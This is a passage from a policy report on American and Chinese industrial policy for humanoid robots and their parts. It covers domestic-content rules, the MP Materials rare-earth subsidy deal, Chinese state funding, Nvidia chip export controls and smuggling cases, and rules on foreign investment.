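Counting allied parts would also let American companies bring new models to market sooner. A robot built in Ohio with $58,000 of Japanese actuators and $18,000 of other foreign parts would go from no domestic content to 76%, and would pass. More sales would give the company the production experience it needs to lower its costs.

Opponents can reply that such a rule would bring little manufacturing home. A company could import a complete kit of Japanese parts, assemble it in Ohio and call the robot domestic. That arrangement would help little in a war that cut off shipping from Japan. An American motor maker would also lose the guaranteed market that the present rule gives it, and might never build its factory.

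Chinese content could also enter through allied suppliers. The test ignores what is inside a component, so if it counted components from allies, actuators assembled in Taiwan from Chinese motors, gears and magnets would pass. American inspectors would also find those factories harder to check than domestic ones.

On balance, the case for counting allied parts in civilian robots is stronger than the case against. American makers are still too small to support suppliers for every part, and the present rule does not address magnets, the most serious dependence. The wartime objection is a good reason to keep some motor and actuator production in the United States, but not to require every warehouse robot to be mostly American. A rule could require a modest American share, perhaps 30%, and cap Chinese parts, including those inside larger components. Companies would have to trace their parts further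 back, but applicants for a Conditional Approval already have to declare the origin of each component.

The House defence bill and AUVSI's proposals treat allies differently from adversaries, and the government could do the same in the tariff talks. It could offer allies credit under the content test and low duties on their machines in return for limits on Chinese parts in the actuators they export and some investment in American factories. Its tariff threat is weaker than it looks because Japanese and German negotiators know that American factories can't replace their precision machines soon. Washington has also made a deal with Europe harder to reach. In late November 2026 it proposed new tariffs on major trading partners, including the European Union and China, over what it considers excess manufacturing capacity, according to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including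 EU and China* (2026). European governments have less reason to make concessions on robots if their other exports will face new duties anyway.

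## Subsidies and other state incentives

Subsidies use taxpayers' money to cover part of the cost of domestic production. They do not change the price of foreign machines, whereas tariffs raise costs for the factories that use those machines. So far the United States has given large subsidies to magnet makers and very little to makers of robots or their other parts. China invests directly in robot makers, pays for training sites for their robots and buys many of the finished machines.

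### How incentives change a company's decision

A company builds a factory if it expects sales to cover the cost and leave enough profit to justify the risk. A grant or an investment tax credit lowers that cost. If an actuator line costs $20 million, as in the earlier example, a 25% grant reduces the cost to $15 million. A company that makes only 150 robots would then need to recover $100,000 from each one instead of $133,000, which is still far too much. At 5,100 robots, the line adds $2,900 to the cost of each with the grant and $3,900 without it. While volumes are low, more orders would help far more than a grant.

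A low-interest loan helps a supplier stay in business until its first large order. Repaying $20 million over ten years costs about $3.5 million a year at 12% interest and $2.6 million at 5%. If the government buys shares instead, the company has nothing to repay in a bad year, but its other owners give up part of any future profit.

Governments can also help the factories that buy robots by letting them deduct the full cost from taxable profit at once, instead of over several years. The total deduction is the same, but the factory gets the tax saving sooner. On a $100,000 robot cell, with a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, that is worth about $3,600 compared with the usual seven-year schedule. A 25% duty on the $50,000 robot inside the cell would cost the same factory $12,500.

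Companies do respond to this benefit, even though it looks small. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) found that faster write-offs raised American investment in eligible equipment by about 10% in the early 2000s and 17% from 2008 to 2010, and that small firms responded much more than large ones. But a factory gets the same write-off for a Japanese robot as for an American one, so the measure promotes automation rather than domestic robot production.

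A guaranteed price protects a producer if rivals cut theirs, and a guaranteed order protects it if customers don't appear. Either can make a bank more willing to lend. The government takes on the risk, so it may pay nothing if the market does well but could pay a lot if it does badly.

Public money for research and training works more slowly. A company that teaches technicians to grind precision gears loses part of its investment when they leave for a competitor, so companies tend to train too few people.

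### What robot and parts makers can get in the United States

| Measure | Who benefits | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off of machines | Factories that buy robots | About 3.6% of the price | Law since July 2025 |
| Immediate write-off of factory buildings | Manufacturers | About 14% of the building's cost | Law, for construction that starts before 2029 |
| Production tax credit | Makers of battery cells and refiners of critical minerals | $35 per kilowatt-hour of cells, or 10% of refining costs | Law, but the mineral credit phases out from 2031 |
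| MP Materials deal | One mining and magnet company | $400 million in shares, a $150 million loan, and price and profit guarantees | In force |
| Vulcan Elements and ReElement | Magnet making and rare-earth separation | $1.4 billion, including private capital | Agreed in November 2025 |
| USA Rare Earth | Heavy rare earths and magnets | Up to $1.6 billion | Letter of intent in January 2026 |
| Texas incentives | MP's second magnet plant | $200 million | Awarded |
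| National Robotics Commission Act | The whole industry | A commission to help plan federal policy | Proposed |

The value of each write-off is calculated with the same tax and discount rates as before. A company gets no benefit from a write-off until it has taxable profit. Most humanoid start-ups lose money, so they benefit least from the main federal tax breaks for factories, even though they have the greatest need for cash.

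Congress designed the battery credit for cars and power grids. A cell maker would earn about $105 for a humanoid's 3 kilowatt-hour battery. The law also pays $10 per kilowatt-hour for assembling cells into modules, but only for modules of at least 7 kilowatt-hours, so a humanoid's battery is too small to qualify.

Robbins cites the federal support for Vulcan Elements, ReElement and USA Rare Earth as a model for supporting the production of other robot parts. The scale of this support is a big change for Washington. The law firm Hogan Lovells calculates that the government authorised just over $230 million for medical supplies between 2018 and 2024 under Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets it fund essential production. The Pentagon spent $400 million on MP shares alone.

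No humanoid or actuator maker appears to have received a comparable federal award. Research and training get smaller sums. In 2017 the Pentagon set up the ARM Institute, a robotics research and training centre in Pittsburgh, with about $80 million of federal money. AUVSI wants Congress to increase the institute's funding.

AUVSI also wants tax credits for making robot parts in the United States, cheap loans for factory equipment, and money for a supplier's first qualification runs. Funding those runs could be good value, because a customer won't place a large order until it has tested the part, and a small supplier can't easily pay for months of testing without orders. AUVSI also wants a federal network of manufacturing advisers to help small factories try out robots. Its members would benefit from nearly everything on the list.

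Representatives Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan introduced the National Robotics Commission Act, which Robbins says would coordinate federal efforts and set measurable goals. He told Congress in April that the United States still lacked a specific and fully funded robotics strategy. A commission would not itself pay for production lines, but it could help agencies avoid contradictory policies, such as banning foreign factory vehicles while subsidising the chip plants that use them.

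### The MP Materials deal

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to support MP Materials from its California mine through to finished magnets:

- It bought $400 million of preferred shares that it can convert into ordinary ones, and received a warrant to buy more at $30.03 each. Together these would make it the largest shareholder, with about 15%, according to *MP Materials lands multi-billion Pentagon deal*.
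- It offered a 12-year, $150 million loan for separating heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium.
- For ten years it guarantees MP at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr), the main rare-earth ingredient of strong magnets.
- It promised that customers would buy every magnet from a new plant, called 10X, for ten years after its construction.
- It guaranteed 10X annual earnings of $140 million before interest, tax and depreciation, rising by 2% a year, as Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026) sets out.

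JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs also committed $1 billion in financing for the plant. Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials announces transformational partnership with the US Department of Defense* calls the government's purchase of shares and a warrant the first deal of its kind in modern times, as far as the firm knows.

Both defence and commercial customers will buy the magnets covered by the purchase promise, according to the announcement reproduced in Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*. In *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*, Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy expects the output of MP's two magnet plants to exceed projected defence demand by the end of the decade. Robot makers could therefore get some of the magnets if they sign contracts before carmakers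 take them all.

#### A price-floor example

The government pays MP the difference between the floor and the market price:

payment per kilogram = max(0, $110 − market price)

On the day of the announcement, Argus, which tracks commodity prices, put NdPr in China at about $63 per kilogram. At that price the government would pay $47. If MP produced 4,000 tonnes a year, a little more than its rate in early 2026, the yearly bill would be:

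| Market price per kg | Payment per kg | Payment on 4,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $70 | $280 million |
| $63 | $47 | $188 million |
| $90 | $20 | $80 million |
| $120 | $0 | $0, and the government can share in the gain |

Suppose MP's full cost were $80 per kilogram. It would lose $17 on each kilogram at the Chinese price but earn $30 with the floor, so it could afford to expand. Chinese producers could no longer drive MP out of business by cutting their prices, though each cut would increase what the American government pays. MP would also keep any savings from cutting costs. The earnings guarantee for 10X gives MP less reason to economise, because while earnings are below $140 million a year, any savings would mainly reduce what the government owes.

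Unlike a tariff, the price floor doesn't make magnets more expensive for robot makers, because the government pays the difference. The subsidy per robot is also small, at about $66 if a humanoid uses 4 kg of magnets, which require roughly 1.4 kg of NdPr oxide subsidized at $47 per kilogram. For 100,000 humanoids, that is under $7 million a year, compared with the $3.6 billion that non-Chinese actuators would add to costs.

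#### What has happened since

The price-floor guarantee took effect on 1 October 2025. MP Materials recorded $51.0 million from it in the fourth quarter of 2025, when it produced 718 tonnes of NdPr oxide. At July's Chinese price, MP would have received only about $34 million for that output under the guarantee. Either the benchmark price was much lower than in July or the guarantee also covered other material, perhaps stock that MP had not yet refined.

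In the first quarter of 2026, MP Materials recorded another $42.3 million from the guarantee. Its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were $36.6 million, so without that money it would have lost nearly $6 million on that measure. By the same calculation, it would have lost about $12 million in the previous quarter.

Part of this dependence comes from MP giving up its Chinese customers. In 2024 about 70% of its revenue came from partly processed ore, which it sold mainly to China. It stopped those sales in July 2025 to comply with the Pentagon deal, and now refines more of the ore itself.

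MP's NdPr output in the first quarter of 2026 was 63% higher than a year earlier, and in the third quarter it sold 1,020 tonnes, up 94%. *MP Materials Gains 3% as Traders Pick Winners Among Critical-Minerals Stocks* (Moadel, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $147.7 million and a small adjusted profit where analysts had expected a loss. But $31.6 million of that revenue came from a one-time sale to an American aerospace and defence customer, without which revenue would have fallen short of forecasts.

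Magnets are taking longer. MP made its first ones on commercial equipment at its smaller Texas plant in late 2025, and told investors in November 2026 that General Motors had finished testing them. Saleable deliveries were to begin in the fourth quarter, about a year after the first magnets were made, even though the buyer had already signed up. A robot maker switching to a new magnet supplier would probably face a similar wait.

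MP Materials began building its 10X plant in Northlake, Texas, in early 2026. The company's new line for heavy rare earths will run partly on ore bought from other companies, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). MP needs this ore because its own contains little dysprosium or terbium. The Center on Global Energy Policy suggests financing a mine in Brazil to supply some of this ore. It also says China has taken away the passports of some rare-earth experts to stop them from helping foreign competitors.

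The government's $400 million investment has gained value so far. The ordinary shares it could get for that money were worth about $505 million at the share price of $37.95 that Moadel gives for 12 November 2026. The guarantees are likely to cost much more than that gain. MIT CEEPR (2026), an energy policy centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that federal support for MP will cost between $0.9 billion and $2.7 billion in today's money. The highest estimate is close to 45% of the value of MP's expected output during the agreement.

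### What China offers

China supports robotics with national and city funds, bank loans and purchases. Robbins lists a national venture fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies, a $14 billion robotics and AI fund in Beijing, and a $77 million fund in Shanghai for AI-driven robots. He adds that state-controlled banks increased their industrial lending by about $1.9 trillion over four years.

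Adding these figures together would greatly overstate the subsidy to robots. The national fund covers several industries over 20 years and depends partly on money from local governments and private investors. If it reached its target and spent evenly, it would invest about $7 billion a year across all those industries. The bank loans cover all of manufacturing, and companies have to repay them. Venture funds get shares in return for their money, so the subsidy is only the part that a private investor would not have provided on the same terms.

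State investors are common in the humanoid industry. State-linked funds back at least four of its five leading companies, according to *China tech war expands to humanoid robots*. The state didn't necessarily create these companies. Unitree's founder, for example, started the company in 2016 with 2 million yuan from an early investor. State funds may have helped such companies grow faster, but it is hard to tell how much private money the funds replaced.

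Local governments also subsidise buyers. During a robot sales festival in August 2025, Beijing's E-Town development zone offered companies up to 250,000 yuan towards robot purchases and individuals up to 1,500 yuan. The company subsidy could cut the price of a 300,000-yuan industrial humanoid to 50,000 yuan, well below the 160,000 yuan at which Guotai Securities thought one became worth buying. But a company that buys a robot at the subsidised price may not buy a second one at full price.

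State support also extends to centres that collect training data for humanoids. A humanoid needs many examples of each task, and human operators have to record them by guiding real robots. Shanghai opened a centre in January 2025 with room for about 100 humanoids from different makers. A small company can use data from such a centre without buying dozens of robots and hiring operators itself.

Officials in Beijing have become worried about the results. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. She warned that too many similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research. The agency still expects the industry to be worth 400 billion yuan by 2030. Unitree and UBTech, two of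 the biggest sellers, together earned about 1.7 billion yuan from humanoids in 2025.

Local subsidies probably contribute to the crowding. City officials want a successful local robot company and have little reason to close a weak one so that a rival in another province can grow. Some duplication is useful early on, since nobody yet knows which design will work best. It becomes wasteful when cities keep supporting companies that copied a design and can't sell it.

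### Japan, South Korea and Europe

Japan used state investment to build a source of rare earths outside China long before the United States did. After China restricted exports in 2010, a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner that separates its ore in Malaysia. They eased the terms of their loans when low prices nearly ruined Lynas. The company is now the largest rare-earth producer outside China and supplies Japanese magnet makers, but Japan still buys most of its rare earths from China. The support was much cheaper than the MP deal but took much longer to produce a secure company.

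South Korea has focused more on the robots. In April 2025, its government brought manufacturers, universities and parts makers together in the K-Humanoid Alliance, which aims for more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in public and private investment by 2030. The alliance could help with the scale problem, since companies such as Hyundai can both buy humanoids and supply their parts.

The European Union's robotics funding goes mainly to research. Its rules limit how much national governments can subsidise individual companies, with exceptions for poorer regions and important supply chains. An EU grant of under €20 million helped pay for a magnet factory in Narva, Estonia, which opened in 2025. Europe's approach wastes less money on rival national champions but gives companies less help moving from prototype to mass production.

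### Is the money well spent?

The case for subsidies is strongest where companies can't earn enough from providing something the whole country needs. A robot maker that pays extra for American magnets bears the full cost, but other companies also benefit from having a supplier that would keep running if China stopped exports. A new magnet company also faces the risk that Chinese prices will fall as soon as its plant opens. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that Chinese overproduction has damaged projects elsewhere this way in recent years. Private lenders are unlikely to take on that risk for ten years.

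A funding gap is harder to find among makers of finished humanoids, because the leading American companies can raise money without grants. Investors put more than $1 billion into Figure AI in 2025, for example. Makers of gears and roller screws draw less attention and have fewer sources of capital.

#### Would companies have invested anyway?

Companies have an incentive to tell governments that they won't build without aid. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and colleagues (2019) tested whether aid changes what companies do. They studied British investment grants, using changes in European rules about which areas qualified. The grants raised manufacturing employment only at smaller firms, while large firms seem to have taken the money without hiring more people.

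The Texas award to MP looks like a subsidy of that kind. MP had already agreed with the Pentagon in July 2025 to build 10X in the United States, and only the site was undecided. The $200 million may have brought the plant to Texas, but MP would have built it somewhere in the United States anyway. MP was also preparing its smaller magnet plant before the federal deal.

The Pentagon's money probably made 10X possible. MP had $851 million in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2024 but had not committed to a plant on that scale. After the deal, banks promised it $1 billion, and it sold about $750 million of new shares. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, credit the deal with enabling a massive expansion that could make American magnets competitive worldwide. It is too early to judge their competitiveness because 10X won't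 open until 2028.

MIT CEEPR calls the deal "both too much and too little" because it concentrates support on one company without creating a framework that others could use. MP's chief executive, James Litinsky, thinks spreading the money would be a mistake, and told investors that most rival projects "simply will not work at virtually any price", according to Kitco. He benefits if Washington believes him, but many small mining projects do fail. The government has hedged by also backing Vulcan Elements and USA Rare Earth, though it negotiated each deal separately. An auction, in which companies bid the lowest price floor they could accept, would have shown more clearly how much support each company needed.

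#### Can the support end?

South Korea is the most encouraging precedent. In the 1970s its government directed cheap credit and tax breaks to heavy industries such as steel, machinery and shipbuilding. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, found that the favoured industries grew faster than others, that companies buying their products also benefited, and that many of the gains lasted after the programme ended in 1979. Korean companies had to compete in export markets, which gave them a reason to improve. An American robot maker that only has to satisfy the FCC's domestic-content test faces less pressure to do so.

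China's shipbuilding programme of the 2000s was much less efficient. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *China's Industrial Policy*, estimate that subsidies raised China's share of the world market by over 40%, but that shipbuilders' profits rose by only 18 cents for each dollar the government spent. Subsidies for new companies were the most wasteful, because they attracted small and inefficient yards that later stood idle. China's 150 humanoid makers could also include many inefficient companies whose factories end up idle. If the aim is to control production rather than make a profit, though, the programme succeeded, and China is now the world's largest shipbuilder.

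American experience is mixed too. The Energy Department lent $535 million to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, and $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan ahead of schedule in 2013. A government that funds new factories will have some failures, so one bankruptcy is weak evidence about a whole programme.

MP's price guarantee ends in 2035, but the company's results so far suggest that it could struggle without the guarantee if Chinese prices stay low. Larger volumes should reduce its costs. If costs don't fall enough, the government will have to choose between extending its support and losing a supplier that weapons makers will by then rely on. The government will also be MP's largest shareholder, which may make it slow to withdraw. The Center on Global Energy Policy doubts that Washington could easily repeat the arrangement for other materials because, unlike most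 of them, rare earths are vital to defence, restricted by China, and traded in a market small enough to support at reasonable cost.

The government could subsidize actuators with a tax credit that shrinks as production grows. Under the learning curve described earlier, an American company would spend a total of about $55 million more than it would at today's Chinese prices before its actuators matched those prices, after about 9,400 robots. A credit that started at $36,000 per robot and fell to zero at that point would cover the difference. Companies would receive the credit only for what they produced, and they would know from the start when it would end. If Chinese prices kept falling, however, the company's actuators would still cost more than Chinese ones when the credit ended, and the company would probably ask for more support.

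The credit would also have to go to the robot maker rather than the actuator maker, because cheaper American actuators can push a robot below the FCC's domestic-content threshold. If the robot maker paid the full $58,000 for its actuators and claimed the credit afterwards, its robot would probably still meet the threshold.

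## American limits on exports and investment

The US government subsidises American suppliers and restricts what American companies can sell to China and invest in there. Chinese humanoid makers depend on American computers and software, much as American makers depend on Chinese actuators. So far the US government has mostly not restricted sales of those computers and software. Its export limits target the large chips that train AI models in data centres, and its investment rules cover the AI that controls a robot but not the robot's motors or gears.

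### Nvidia's part in a Chinese humanoid

Chang and colleagues list UBTech, Galbot, EngineAI and AgiBot, along with Unitree, among the first Chinese robot makers to receive the Jetson Thor, an Nvidia computer for robots. Unitree trains its robots with Isaac Lab, in which many virtual copies of a robot practise a movement at once and the software rewards the attempts that work. Galbot used a related program, Isaac Sim, to build a collection of simulated hand grasps.

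Cheung identified software and simulation as bottlenecks for Chinese robotics in October 2025. In March 2026, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) still described the industry's dependence on Nvidia and foreign cloud services as substantial. In Unitree's H2 Plus robot, Nvidia supplies the main chips and simulation system, while Unitree supplies the body and motion control. The state magazine Beijing Review is concerned about how profits will be divided, and compares this arrangement to personal computers and smartphones, where Chinese manufacturers took the hardware risks while American companies owned the most profitable parts.

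Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's robot computers are better than those for its software. The basic version of Unitree's G1 runs on a processor from the Chinese company Rockchip, and only the education version adds a Jetson. D-Robotics, a spin-off from the Chinese car-chip maker Horizon Robotics, advertises a robot computer that does 560 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about the same as Jetson Thor on paper, but a robot maker that switched would have to rewrite and retest software that its engineers built around Nvidia's tools.

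Chinese developers can run simulations in MuJoCo, which Google DeepMind distributes for free. Nvidia has also published the code of Isaac Lab, and American export rules generally don't apply to openly published software. Washington could stop Nvidia from helping Chinese customers, but it could not take back software they have already downloaded. A cut-off would therefore probably force Chinese makers to spend months on engineering and accept some loss of performance in their best robots, rather than stop production.

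### What the export rules cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, mainly by their total processing performance. For chips not meant for data centres, the limit is 4,800. Jetson Thor does about 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations a second without the shortcut behind Nvidia's higher advertised figure. Multiplying 1,035 by the 4 bits gives a score of about 4,140. A successor 16% faster would reach the limit, and Nvidia would then need a licence or an exception to sell it in China. Chang and colleagues expect that controls could eventually extend to robot computers as they become more powerful.

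| Product | Use in robotics | Sale to an ordinary Chinese robot maker |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | The robot's onboard computer | No licence needed |
| Isaac Lab | Training in simulation | Code openly published |
| Nvidia H200 | Training large models | Possible with a licence |
| Nvidia Blackwell data-centre chips | Training the largest models | Needs a licence that BIS normally refuses |
| Renting restricted chips abroad | Training without owning chips | The data centre may need a licence |

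BIS made it possible to export the H200 to China in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, a seller may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. This quota is generous because American data centres buy so many chips. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

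### The Nvidia diversion case

In November 2026 a dispute over Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, made chip smuggling a major political issue. American officials suspect that it helped to send Nvidia chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) confirms these steps:

- Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity.
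- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

No charges against Megaspeed were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking the law and says its chief executive left in August 2025 (黃, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, 2026). American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, but the Justice Department has not confirmed this and Beijing denies it.

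Nvidia's board dismissed chief executive Jensen Huang over the case and reinstated him 11 days later, after hearing from senior US officials, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). In his written statement to the Senate (2026), Huang said he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, or that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and developed software to help detect smuggling. In a private interview with House members, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026), so his testimony settled little about what the company knew.

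The evidence for chip smuggling in general is stronger than the evidence that Megaspeed took part in it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling.

The number of restricted chips that have reached China is much less certain. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that enough restricted Nvidia chips have arrived to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, that would be about 750,000 chips. They note that China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese-origin servers than Taiwan records server exports to China. Ordinary servers and indirect shipping explain part of that gap,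 but servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is what an AI server costs.

Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips per server, that is about 220,000 chips, less than a third of their total. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes not covered by these statistics, so the 1.5-gigawatt figure depends heavily on the firm's private data. The prices also don't show which chips each server contained.

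### Renting restricted chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS blocked much of this renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

The interim US rule on remote access to GPUs requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined performance score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Operators must add together sites that work as one system, so they can't avoid the limit by splitting a centre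 into smaller buildings.

Advanced chips now also need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American parent. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The same article reports that the rule has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business.

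The new threshold should affect robot makers less than companies building chatbots. Training OpenVLA, a robot-control model from a Stanford-led team, took 64 older Nvidia A100 chips about two weeks. Computing power equal to the threshold could do the same training in about nine hours. A robot company could still lose its computing supplier, because the threshold appears to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together.

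Larger robot models would be harder to train under the rule. Nvidia used 10,000 H100 chips for three months to train Cosmos, a group of models that predict how a physical scene will change. That is about 13 times the threshold. If humanoids come to need such models, chip controls will affect Chinese robotics much more than they do now.

The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). One gap in the controls is that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues note.

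### An American fund and a Chinese humanoid maker

Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has restricted some American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The rule bans some investments and requires investors to report others, including investments in AI for controlling robotic systems.

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $20 million for 5% of a private company in Shenzhen that builds humanoids and develops the AI that controls them. The fund would have to check three things:

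1. **Does the company develop AI to control robots?** It does, so the investment is at least reportable.
2. **Is the AI meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or did training take more than 10²⁵ operations?** Either would make the investment illegal. OpenVLA took roughly 10²² operations, a thousand times less, so an ordinary robot model would be well below the limit.
3. **Is the company on certain US restriction lists?** If it is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, the investment is illegal even if the AI is purely civilian.

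If the company passes the second and third checks, the fund can invest without permission but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. OpenVLA would also fall below the 10²³ operations at which a deal must be reported whatever the AI is used for, so without the robot category the Treasury might never learn of such deals.

The same fund could buy ordinary shares in Unitree on the stock market without notifying anyone, because the rule exempts publicly traded securities. The Pentagon's listing of Unitree does not change this, because that list, unlike some others, does not turn a reportable deal into a banned one. The fund could also finance a Chinese actuator factory, because the rule does not cover motors and gears.

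Congress expanded the programme in December 2025 and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules, which could change some of these answers. Even a complete ban on American investment would probably do little to slow Chinese humanoid makers, because most of the leading ones already have state-linked investors. They would lose advice and foreign contacts more than money.

### Foreign buyers and China's own limits

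The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It can examine any deal that gives a foreign buyer control, including purchases of robotics companies. It can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The committee can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block it.

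When Midea bought KUKA in 2016, KUKA sold its American aerospace business to help win approval. American investment screening still allows some Chinese takeovers. In early 2026, the Chinese manufacturer Picea took over iRobot, the Massachusetts company that developed the Roomba, through bankruptcy.

CFIUS generally does not review a factory that a foreign company builds from scratch, unless the land is near a sensitive site. A Chinese company would therefore face more scrutiny for buying a small gear workshop in Ohio than for building a large robot plant there.

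Since 2021, China has also required a security review when a foreign investor would gain control of a company in a sensitive field, such as key technologies. It removed the last nationwide ownership limits on manufacturing in November 2024, so it would normally allow an American fund to buy 5% of a humanoid maker. A takeover would be much harder. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, which suggests that founders can't escape Chinese controls just by relocating. From 29 December, Beijing will also be able to stop a buyer from taking robot designs abroad by refusing a licence for the know-how.

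### Subsidiaries, joint ventures and plants in third countries

American controls apply to certain buyers and also to certain chips, even when those chips are made or resold abroad. A chip made in Taiwan falls under US law if its design or manufacture relied on certain American technology, and the law still applies when a Malaysian owner resells it. For most goods, a small share of American content does not bring a foreign product under US law. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule makes no such allowance for chips meant for a data centre it restricts. China's suspended rule on foreign magnets with 0.1% Chinese content works in a similar way.

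The November rule also classifies subsidiaries by their ultimate parent, so it treats a Chinese company's Singapore branch as Chinese. Rules based on named companies are easier to avoid. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but it suspended this change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It is unclear whether the suspension has continued since then.

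The Treasury's investment rule also applies outside the United States. An American fund can't avoid it by investing through a foreign company it controls, or by forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner to develop the same AI. An independent Japanese or Emirati fund can still invest, though an American who works there may not knowingly direct a deal that the rule would ban for an American fund.

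American rules can classify the same Chinese-owned plant in a third country differently. In 2023 Sanhua and Leaderdrive, both reported suppliers to Tesla's Optimus, planned a joint venture in Mexico to make strain-wave gears. Gears made there would usually count as Mexican for tariffs, but as foreign under the FCC's test, just as gears from Japan would. If the venture wanted to rent a large number of AI chips, the November rule could apply because its parent companies are Chinese. An American buyer would get a shorter delivery route but would still depend on Chinese owners, and perhaps on Chinese machines and know-how.

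### Slowing a rival, or helping it become independent?

There is fairly good evidence that chip controls slow Chinese AI, at least in the short run. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Companies have little reason to exaggerate such problems to their investors. Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap between leading Chinese and American models could widen through 2027. Neither report is about robots, whose makers still have access to Jetson computers and need less computing for training.

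Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts also told AFP the restrictions add to China's incentive to develop its own advanced chips. That is probably true, but Beijing wants independence from Nvidia anyway. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The controls therefore speed up a policy that China would follow without them, though it is hard to tell by how much.

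Nvidia still sells its robotics computers in China, and Chinese companies still choose them over domestic ones. This supports the view that keeping a good product on the market delays substitutes. The sales also help Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, build better robots.

Lost sales matter more for data-centre chips than for robot computers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when the US government stopped sales of its H20 chip to China. Its Jetson Thor robot computer costs about $3,000 per module in volume. Even if Chinese makers put one in each of 50,000 humanoid robots a year, Nvidia's revenue from those modules would be $150 million, less than 0.1% of its sales.

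Retaliation could be much more expensive. China announced its broad rare-earth controls in October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, and the two governments suspended both measures in the same truce. This is stronger evidence of a link between American and Chinese controls than the timing of China's new robot licences, which followed the November chip rule by 11 days. If Washington cut off robot computers and Beijing responded by withholding actuators, a Chinese maker would have to replace a $3,000 part that has domestic alternatives, while an American maker would have to replace all its robot's actuators at more than twice the price.
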